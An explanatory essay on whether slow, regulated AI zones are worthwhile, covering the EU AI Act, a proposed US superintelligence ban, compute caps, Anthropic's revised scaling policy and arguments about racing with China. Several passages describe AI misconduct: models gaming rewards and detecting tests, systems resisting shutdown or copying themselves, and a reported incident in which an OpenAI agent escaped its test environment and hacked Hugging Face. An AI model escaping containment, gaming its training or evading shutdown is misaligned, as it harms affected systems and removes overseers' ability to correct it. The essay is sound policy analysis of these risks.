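# Are slow, regulated AI zones worth having when superintelligence is uncertain and others will go ahead?

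## What a slow, regulated AI zone is

A slow AI zone is a country, sector, company or class of AI systems where rules deliberately hold AI to a slower pace than outside. The phrase does not appear in any law. It is shorthand for policies that people mostly debate separately, such as Europe's AI regulation, the approval of medical software and a proposed American ban on the most powerful systems. Under each of these policies, a developer or hospital inside the zone has to wait for a test, a licence or a regulator, while competitors outside do not.

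Some of the reasons for such rules are old, like faulty products and unfair decisions, but the sharpest dispute comes from a newer one. Many leading AI companies say they mean to build superintelligence within a decade or so, and nobody knows what it would do.

### Four terms

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter with more than 71,000 signatures, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the term for AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They think superintelligence could follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research could help build a successor that would be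 even better at building the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and much of the disagreement about timing is about how fast it would happen.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims people did not choose and people can no longer correct or stop them. This can happen without malice or consciousness. Developers train a model partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, so a capable system can learn to earn it in unintended ways. Good behaviour in tests does not show that a system has the intended aims, because many different aims can produce the same behaviour and current models can often tell when someone is testing them. Almost any aim is also easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody trying to shut the system down. Rendall and colleagues compare restraining a superintelligence determined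 to resist with small children trying to control an adult.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of extending them. That work needs a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Regulators are interested in compute because they can count it. In Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, whereas specialised AI chips are scarce, expensive and made by a few large companies. He would require developers to report any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and run, and would ban anything above 10²⁷. He concedes that such a cap gets harder to enforce as chips become cheaper, and that better algorithms may force it lower or make it irrelevant.

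### Four kinds of zone

The European Union is the clearest example of a slow jurisdiction. Its 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, according to their capabilities. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), so some of the rules that make the EU a slow zone are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo judged in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time.

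Medical devices show how one sector can move slowly in a country that otherwise moves fast. In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for diagnosing disease generally needs the Food and Drug Administration to clear or approve it first, while the maker of a general chatbot does not. An example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, illustrates the case for this extra step. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

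A company can also act as a slow zone by restricting access to its own model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. This kind of restriction applies only to that company and lasts only as long as the company keeps it.

A rule can also apply to a class of systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States and leave narrower tools legal. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs,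 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

It is unclear how much AI the ban would leave legal, because the bill defines superintelligence broadly. The definition includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI than to the usual meaning of superintelligence. It also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans, and researchers have already found deception in existing models. The question is hypothetical for now, since Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

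Aguirre draws the line differently in *Engineering the future*, a companion chapter from Keep The Future Human. He sees the danger in systems that are highly capable, highly general and highly autonomous all at once. A system that lacks any of these properties can count as "Tool AI" and stay legal, though one with two of them would still need careful management. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is superhuman but harmless in this sense because it only plays Go.

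### Slowing development and slowing use

Some rules in these zones slow development, the research and training that produce a more capable model. A compute cap does this, as would the part of the Sanders–Casar bill that would make firms submit plans to a regulator before they start building. Other rules slow use, so that a hospital, a bank or the public has to wait for a model that already exists. Medical-device approval works this way, as did Anthropic's restriction, which kept one model from most customers but did not stop the company's work on the next.

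A place that builds no frontier models can slow only their use, because it has no training run to stop. Europe is close to that position. It has some model builders, such as the French company Mistral, but the companies at the frontier are mostly American, and Europe has leverage over them because they want to sell there.

Whether a zone slows the use of AI or its development determines which dangers it can reduce. Slow use protects people inside the zone from harms such as a bad diagnosis or an unfair loan decision. It does very little against loss of control, since a system that escaped its makers in California would not stop at the border of a country that had declined to license it. Slow development could reduce that danger for everyone, but only if the developer that slows down is near the frontier.

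*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) observes that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief in an all-powerful superintelligence, and so concentrate on slowing capabilities. People who doubt that AI will sweep existing institutions aside more often work on limiting its adoption. The paper accepts that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but objects to making the status quo the goal. Its example is the resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers.

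A slow zone is easy to confuse with a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets chosen firms try out a product under supervision, for a limited time and often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator made the idea popular in 2016, and the EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Unlike a sandbox, which has looser rules than its surroundings, a slow zone has stricter ones, though it can contain sandboxes.

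Unlike a slow zone, a worldwide pause would apply everywhere. The Future of Life Institute's signatories ask for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built "safely and controllably". They name no country, but the demand makes most sense as a global one because, as Keep The Future Human explains, a developer can generally get round a local ban by moving. A slow zone can't avoid this problem, since by definition someone outside it is free to continue.

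### What nobody knows

The most visible uncertainty is whether and when superintelligence will arrive. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds of such a researcher before 2029.

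The forecasters' biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters turned this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. Their methods now give dates for the automated researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

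In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. Forecasts that can move by more than a year in one quarter are good evidence that something fast is happening, but they are a poor basis for planning around any one date. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it describes a world in which slow zones either do not exist or have not substantially slowed AI development.

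On the same day, Kapoor and colleagues published a very different view. They too expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models. In their example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but the drugs will then enter clinical trials that take years, partly because of regulation and partly because testing on people is risky.

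The two groups are partly forecasting different things. A laboratory could automate its research in 2027 while most hospitals carried on much as before. But the groups disagree about whether AI can do open-ended research, where nobody can simply check the answer. Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents write research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. That is a first result from a test they plan to repeat, and METR's estimate is rough, so neither does much to settle the disagreement.

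Other informed guesses vary even more. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) surveys reactions to the METR report. In it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but many others are sceptical. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though forecasts have since moved considerably earlier.

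Knowing when superintelligence will arrive would not tell us whether people could control it. Forty per cent of the researchers in that 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar's review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none.

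President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This assumes that the winner could keep control of the system and use it to dominate others for good. If the winner lost control, the AI would hold the power. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues review doubt that the winner could achieve lasting dominance, because rivals could steal the technology or find countermeasures. If one country did become dominant, its government might use the advantage against its own citizens.

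### Two premises and three views

The argument over slow zones starts from two premises. One is that the outcome of superintelligence is unknown and could be very good or very bad. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the Sanders–Casar bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". The other is that some developers, or at least one, will proceed regardless. A 2020 study cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

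Most people in the debate accept some version of both premises, that superintelligence is uncertain and that others will go ahead, but disagree about which should decide whether to slow down. Those who give more weight to the uncertainty tend to favour a unilateral slowdown, which means slowing down even if others don't. The Sanders–Casar pause would be unilateral because it would bind American developers without waiting for a treaty, although the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements.

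People who give more weight to rivals going ahead conclude that nobody should slow down alone. Trump put this bluntly in his speech, saying that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot" and should stay there.

The remaining view is to slow down only together with rivals, under an agreement or a common regulator. Lifland and colleagues lean this way, and ideally want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. People who hold this view share the doubts about stopping alone, but they focus on getting an agreement rather than on staying ahead, as the second camp does.

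## The case for slowing down in one place even if others do not

Making advanced AI safe takes time, and a developer in a race may not have enough of it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that even people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the obvious response of building it more slowly. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that if there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by restraining AI, then people who rule out restraint are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, but writes only for himself.

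Neither Grace nor Carlsmith argues outright for slowing down alone. Grace tentatively guesses that some efforts to slow AI in the near term are worth making, though she says she could go either way. Carlsmith supports restraint by companies, countries and groups of countries, but thinks one cautious actor can easily achieve too little. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that even Pause AI, one of the most radical campaign groups, mainly wants an international pause under a treaty. So the case for a unilateral slowdown is mostly that it could be useful before there is an agreement, or if there never is one.

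Carlsmith describes two ways one developer or country can slow down. It can burn a lead, using its lead over rivals to do safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race, slowing down or stopping even though others will overtake it. Burning a lead is easier to defend than dropping out, but it can last only until the lead runs out.

### Reasons to drop out

Fear of falling behind makes developers hurry, so each one that leaves the race takes a little pressure off the rest. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has warned that this fear could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. How much pressure one departure removes depends on who leaves. Nobody at the frontier would notice if a distant follower stopped, but a leader sets the pace and helps others keep up.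 Writers in Lawfare who reject the idea of an AI race argue that competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer new AI, so racing ahead often speeds them up. A leader that stopped would no longer give its competitors new advances to copy.

The usual objection is that somebody else would take the place of a lab that slowed down. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who guessed that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. She thinks even a year could be worth a great deal. Safety researchers would get further, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion might change as fast as it did in February 2020, when covid was spreading. She also objects to treating a rule as worthless because it fails to stop every dangerous project. It is harder to say whether a lone slowdown would delay the danger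 by a year, because that depends on how far behind the other developers are.

A slowdown might also reassure rivals, though the evidence is indirect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that if other states saw American AI as a severe threat, they might take extreme preventive action against the United States, and that the country could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. But a country could in principle show restraint in how it uses AI while still building it at full speed.

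Another reason to drop out is that a second reckless project adds its own danger. Suppose two developers each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both would fail in exactly the same circumstances, perhaps because they share a flawed training method, the total risk stays at 20%. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%, so a developer that drops out removes 16 percentage points of risk. Carlsmith makes the same point without numbers, arguing that one developer's alignment work, its effort to give a system the intended aims, may fail where another's succeeds, so one country's rush can add to the risk its rival's rush already creates.

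The true figure is presumably between those two. Frontier companies train their models in similar ways, which makes shared failures likely, but they do not all test and contain the models in the same way.

If a careless superintelligence project will go ahead anyway, adding a careful one can increase the total risk. If the careless project has a 20% chance of failure and the careful one has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one fails is 24%, assuming independence. Some developers say that careful people should build superintelligence before careless people do, but this lowers the total risk only if the careful developer gets there first and then stops the careless project or makes it safer. Careful developers usually have something like this in mind, so much depends on whether the winner of a race could control what the losers do.

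Carlsmith notes that a developer that leaves the frontier could put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results for everyone still racing. In one of Grace's simple models, a careful side does best by working only on safety, even though a racing rival gets only half the benefit of that work. But she chose the numbers and says the result is sensitive to them.

The rival might ignore the research, as Grace's friends objected. The research might also get worse. Some safety problems may appear only in the most capable systems, and Carlsmith himself places much of his hope in using AI to do alignment research, which requires fairly capable AI. A developer that stopped training new models could keep studying the ones it had, so its research would probably lose value gradually.

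Grace also argues that people can hold back a valuable technology. She reports that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, though they have no explicit agreement against it and she thinks it would make them more competitive. China imprisoned someone who edited the genes of babies.

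These cases show that governments and scientists do sometimes forgo large benefits. They are weaker evidence about AI, since no companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop these technologies. The strep vaccine also shows that caution can lead to many deaths.

### Refusing to take part

Someone could drop out of the AI race without expecting to change the outcome. Carlsmith's examples of people who might drop out include those who decide that destroying humanity themselves is unacceptable "even if someone else is going to do it anyways". Most people accept this kind of reasoning in ordinary life, such as when an official refuses a bribe knowing that the next official will take it.

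Grace argues that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world. In surveys she cites, the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. She asks how confident any responsible person can be that the work is safe when their colleagues are that worried.

A related reason on Carlsmith's list is to act as you hope everyone in your position would act, even if you don't expect them to. If every developer reasons that others will build superintelligence anyway, they could all build it even if no one thinks it is a good idea.

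The argument from refusal suits a person or a company better than a country. An engineer who resigns gives up a job, but a government that withdraws from the frontier decides for millions of citizens, who may still face the danger from abroad and may have fewer means of defence. The argument also lacks a threshold for when the risk from AI becomes unacceptable. Almost everyone would refuse a 50% risk of extinction and accept a risk of one in a trillion, but the principle gives no way to choose a point between them. It also gives no reason to delay tools that do not pose such a risk, such as one that reads X-rays.

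### How a domestic regulator would work

Many companies might like to slow down but fear that their competitors won't. A national regulator can solve this problem within one country by slowing all the companies there together, even if other countries don't slow down. Most of the frontier companies are in the United States, so a slow zone there would cover a large part of frontier AI development.

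Under Carlsmith's model, companies keep competing and keep their methods secret. Before a potentially dangerous step, such as training a much more capable AI system, a developer submits a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for that step, to a neutral body that builds no AI. The body's staff can read the developer's trade secrets but must not pass them to competitors. The developer can legally go ahead only if they approve the case. Each dangerous step needs its own approval, so the developer does not have to stop for one long pause.

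Carlsmith compares the arrangement to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building any. The separation matters to him because one of his main worries about restraint is that it could concentrate power, and a regulator of this kind can stop a powerful system without owning one. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to produce a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, which he says is vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

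The main difficulty is knowing what a convincing safety case would look like. Aviation regulators have decades of flights and crashes to learn from, but Peter Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that researchers are only beginning to work out how AI could cause a catastrophe. He adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities, so test results are hard to translate into a level of risk. A regulator might approve a dangerous model in good faith, or demand so much proof that it approves nothing. Carlsmith warns against the second mistake because he thinks demanding formal proof or near-total consensus ignores the downsides of waiting.

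Grace worries less about ignorant regulators. She argues that if the aim is only to slow down a broad area of work, clumsy rules do that well, usually by accident. She may be right, but such rules would also delay useful tools for hospitals. Carlsmith's model, moreover, depends on a regulator that can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

Enforcement looks more manageable. Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Better algorithms are easier to develop in secret, but governments already outlaw some research, such as work on biological and chemical weapons. Carlsmith expects that a serious effort to restrict algorithmic research would at least strongly deter it. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though still "fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". But he says it may make sense to change the safety standards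 if unapproved projects start to catch up, so a regulator in a slow zone could end up relaxing its rules because of developers it can't reach.

### Building the brakes early

A country can want such a regulator without wanting to stop anything today. The country would gain the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger appears, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, lists what governments should build. They would find out where AI chips are and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres, where inspectors can visit the chips. They would pay for technology to detect from a chip's activity whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. Developers would have to report their models' abilities and any incidents, and inspectors might work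 permanently at their sites, as they do at American nuclear plants.

Barnett argues for starting now because some changes are very hard to reverse. A government can't easily round up chips once they have spread to thousands of owners. Nor can it prove to other governments that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, since the trained parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. People may also come to depend on AI so heavily that they won't accept limits on it. Nobody knows when any of these changes will become too hard to reverse, and Barnett thinks governments may find out only afterwards.

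The first versions of these brakes look cheap. Alexander considered California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the biggest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, while training an upcoming flagship model would probably cost at least $25 billion. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the real figure closer to 1% of training costs. He thought the next round of demands, outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1%. These are rough guesses, and they cover only the cost of having the brakes in place. Holding back a model for a year would cost far more.

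Barnett also doubts that a country could keep the brakes on alone for long. He writes that a state that slows down by itself risks falling behind, so almost any lasting restraint requires countries to verify what their rivals are doing. He still thinks a country should start building the brakes without waiting for others. A lone zone could use them for a short stop, or to show that its side of an agreement would work.

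### What a border can stop

Domestic rules apply to people and organisations inside the country, so they work best against harms that require someone there to act. An AI system can unfairly reject a job applicant only if an employer uses it, and the law can reach the employer. In *It's time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces* (The Conversation, 2023), the legal scholar Antonio Pele gives the example of software that analyses candidates' faces in interviews. Because it learns from people who succeeded in the past, it tends to favour applicants from privileged backgrounds. Pele wants to prohibit it, which a country can do whatever its neighbours decide.

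Colorado's 2024 AI Act took a milder approach to automated decisions. As Alexander describes it, organisations that used AI to make decisions about people had to check the AI for discrimination every year, tell those people about its use and let them appeal. He thinks the paperwork would scare some small businesses and charities away from AI altogether. That is a real drawback, but the protection does not depend on what China or anyone else does.

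A regulator that makes hospitals wait for independent tests of medical software protects their patients from unsafe products, such as the faulty sepsis tool, even if hospitals abroad don't wait. Workplace rules can similarly stop an employer from installing a dangerous machine.

A country can also regulate surveillance by its own police, though those laws may not last. Between 2019 and 2021, about a dozen American cities restricted or banned police use of facial recognition. Pele reports that many began to back away from these rules in 2022 because people thought crime was rising. That pressure came from inside the zone rather than from a foreign rival.

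A country's own rules do much less against harms that start elsewhere. Someone abroad can use AI to attack its computers without its permission, and an AI system could do so without anyone's permission.

A small example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a security test on an AI agent, a system that can carry out long tasks by itself. Cameron (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent escaped from the closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI investigated and found that the agent was its own.

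OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified from its models. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that only its staff could use. A country that licensed AI products before sale could not have blocked this model, because OpenAI was not selling it. Stricter rules on testing might have prevented the attack, but only if they had applied where OpenAI ran the test.

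OpenAI could still investigate the incident and add protections afterwards, so it was not a full loss of control. The agent moved from one company to another, not across a guarded national border, but it travelled over the internet, and a border would not obviously have slowed it down.

Hugging Face also said that its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the breach. This is a problem for slow zones, because a zone that delays defensive tools along with everything else may be less able to protect itself against faster AI outside. Its rules would need an exception for defenders, but the most useful models for defence may be the ones that worry the regulator.

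Engineered disease raises a similar difficulty. A zone can control its own laboratories, but if someone abroad used AI to design a pathogen, an infected traveller could bring it in. The zone's scientists might then want the fastest AI available to help find a vaccine.

Loss of control is the extreme case because, as Carlsmith writes, misaligned superintelligence "does not respect borders". Barnett considers a future system that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. He cites a RAND report on countermeasures such as shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, and notes that even these might not be enough.

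For the most serious harms, a slow zone mainly protects people, including many who live outside it, from what its own developers might do.

### A place to fall back on

A zone that can't keep out every danger might still preserve people and institutions that can manage without AI. Pele's proposal for "AI-free sanctuaries" comes close to this idea. He takes the word "sanctuary" from the churches and monasteries where oppressed people once found refuge. Despite the name, he would allow AI in these spaces but regulate it more strictly. Everyone would have the right to opt out of AI in sensitive areas of life without economic or social disadvantage, and to have a person make the final decision. Public authorities would help decide which areas, such as health and education, and which groups, such as children, need more protection.

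Pele worries mainly that people who rely on AI for knowledge and judgement will lose the ability to think for themselves. His proposed rights would protect people who wanted to keep that ability, but they would not by themselves keep a hospital or a power station running. A right to a human diagnosis is worth little if no doctor has read a scan without AI for ten years. A zone meant as a fallback would have to keep training people for these jobs and giving them regular practice, even when machines did the work better and more cheaply.

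A slow zone would be most valuable if AI failed in a way people could recover from. A widely used model might make the same serious mistake everywhere, or an attack might knock out the services that hospitals and banks depended on. A zone that had kept its older methods could carry on working and teach them to others. Barnett expects restraint to require more sacrifice and become less popular as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, so a zone that depended less on AI could more easily stop using a dangerous system.

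If AI goes well, a slow zone could still suit people who prefer to live with less of it. They would probably have slower medical progress and lower incomes, and their children might not agree with the choice. If the countries outside became much richer and more powerful, the zone would depend on them leaving it alone.

The zone would not work as a fallback in the worst outcomes. A deadly enough pandemic would kill the people whose skills the zone had preserved. Functioning schools and paper records would do little to stop a hostile superintelligence trying to take the zone's land or energy.

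The LessWrong forum note *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* describes a refuge that could survive superintelligence. It asks anyone who sets off runaway AI self-improvement ("fooming") to make sure that every living person can choose to move to a galaxy where AGI is permanently banned. Those who moved would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, and nothing from the rest of the universe could affect them. The only exception to the ban would be an AGI that enforced it, which would plausibly have to stay more capable than the inhabitants forever.

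So the refuge would need a superintelligence that had gone well, which nobody can guarantee. The author accepts this, and proposes the galaxy partly to make people think harder about what they are trusting AI to do. Anyone who expects a self-improving AI to look after humanity should also expect it to keep this promise for trillions of years. The author puts the chance of a good outcome like this below 1%, and would rather ban AI now.

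## The case against slowing down alone

Opponents of slowing down alone argue that if one developer or country stops, others will build the dangerous system anyway. They say those others will probably be less careful, because the people most worried about safety are the most likely to stop. Whoever succeeds gains the power that comes with the system, and that could be an authoritarian state. The party that stopped falls behind, losing its influence over how others build AI and its access to the most capable systems, which safety researchers need.

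Slowing down alone would only waste time and money if others would build the same system with the same care. It would do harm if they would build it more recklessly or use it to dominate everyone else. Recklessness matters most if the first developer to finish could stop the rest, because a careful developer that dropped out might then let a careless one finish first. This argument applies to frontier development, not to rules that make hospitals wait for properly tested software.

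### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Anthropic once promised to pause alone if necessary, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. The company said it would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told Time it made no sense to make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

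Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, gives the fuller argument. The company argues that if one developer paused to work on safety while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, so its case rests on a forecast. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to introduce whatever others do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to follow the ambitious ones if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

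Competition was not the only reason for the change. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial, which Anthropic supported, gave ambiguous results. Some safeguards in the old policy may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND has judged that security good enough to keep out the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", so a company that had promised to wait for it might have waited indefinitely.

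Many outsiders saw Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. The episode is good evidence that lone commitments are hard to keep, but not that a pause would have made the world more dangerous, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the levels where it expected trouble complying.

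The old policy seems to have influenced others. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the ideas helped inform laws in California, New York and Europe. This is the company's assessment of its own influence, and it was building some of the world's best models at the time. Nobody knows whether competitors would have copied a company that had stopped competing.

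Anthropic has since slowed down in a smaller way. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The jump counts against the view that investors always punish caution, though one day's share price is weak evidence. The pause is also a mild test of slowing down alone, since a company can keep training models that it does not release.

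### What safety research loses

Anthropic's worry about losing the ability to do safety research has some merit, because some of that research may require frontier models. A developer that no longer builds frontier models can still buy access to its rivals' products, but it can't study the models they keep in-house, such as the OpenAI research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

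Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that racing harms safety research too. Much of this research looks for warning signs, such as a model that deceives its testers, and a warning is of little use to a developer that feels unable to stop. Also, if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

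This is a strong argument for all frontier developers to slow down together. It is a weaker argument for one developer to slow down alone, because its rivals would keep replacing their models at the old pace.

### Washington and China

In Washington, the objection to slowing down alone is mostly about China. In early September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slowing the development of their models (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson still rejected a moratorium, telling reporters that the United States would "lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

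Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at an event hosted by Breitbart that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Yet Johnson also said that the companies should slow down by themselves if they want to, and Bessent said they can do so "any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). It is hard to hold both positions, because if all the leading American companies slowed themselves, China would gain as much ground as if Congress had ordered them to.

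Johnson and Bessent may object mainly to the government taking charge. Johnson told CNN that Congress knows less about the technology than the companies do, and that the companies can't agree on the guardrails. Bessent thinks the labs want to escape liability for a disaster by making the government responsible for safety. These are reasons to leave the decision to the companies, but they don't show that slowing down would do harm. They also leave nobody to act, because a company says it can't stop if its competitors won't, and the government, which could stop them all, tells each company to decide for itself.

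Both officials support some safeguards. Johnson wants independent auditors and more transparency from developers. He rejected a transnational regulator but expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to make commitments to each other. Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. When Stanciuc (2026) reported the offer in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

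### Giving ground to authoritarian states

Some supporters of restraint share the officials' fear. Carlsmith accepts that restraint by democracies could help authoritarian countries gain a great deal of power through AI and, at the extreme, permanent military and economic dominance. A democracy could lose its lead by regulating its own developers while an authoritarian rival left its developers alone. It could also lose its lead under an international agreement that gave the rival time to catch up or access to trade secrets.

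Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that slowing down alone could let an authoritarian government build superintelligence first. Some of them assume that permanent authoritarian rule would be nowhere near as bad as extinction. Others doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, in which case it hardly matters who builds it. Carlsmith is sceptical that either view justifies ignoring the danger, though he does not try to weigh it against the risk from misaligned AI. He also warns that a badly designed slowdown could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

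The harm from slowing down alone depends on who does it and for how long. A leader loses more by dropping out of the race than by giving up part of its lead. A country with no frontier developers has no lead to lose, though it might still grow more slowly and have less money for defence.

### What the winner would win

The fear of a Chinese victory is greatest if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for much of their paper that AGI could provide such an advantage, but they argue that the winner would still face most of the catastrophic risks.

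They describe five such risks, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Misaligned AI could take over. People in charge of obedient AI could use it to seize power. A frightened rival could start a war to stop a country from getting AGI. Rapid disruptions could weaken one institution after another until society collapsed. People could also gradually hand so many decisions to well-behaved AI that they lost control without any rebellion. A winner that made its AI do exactly as intended would remove only the first of these risks.

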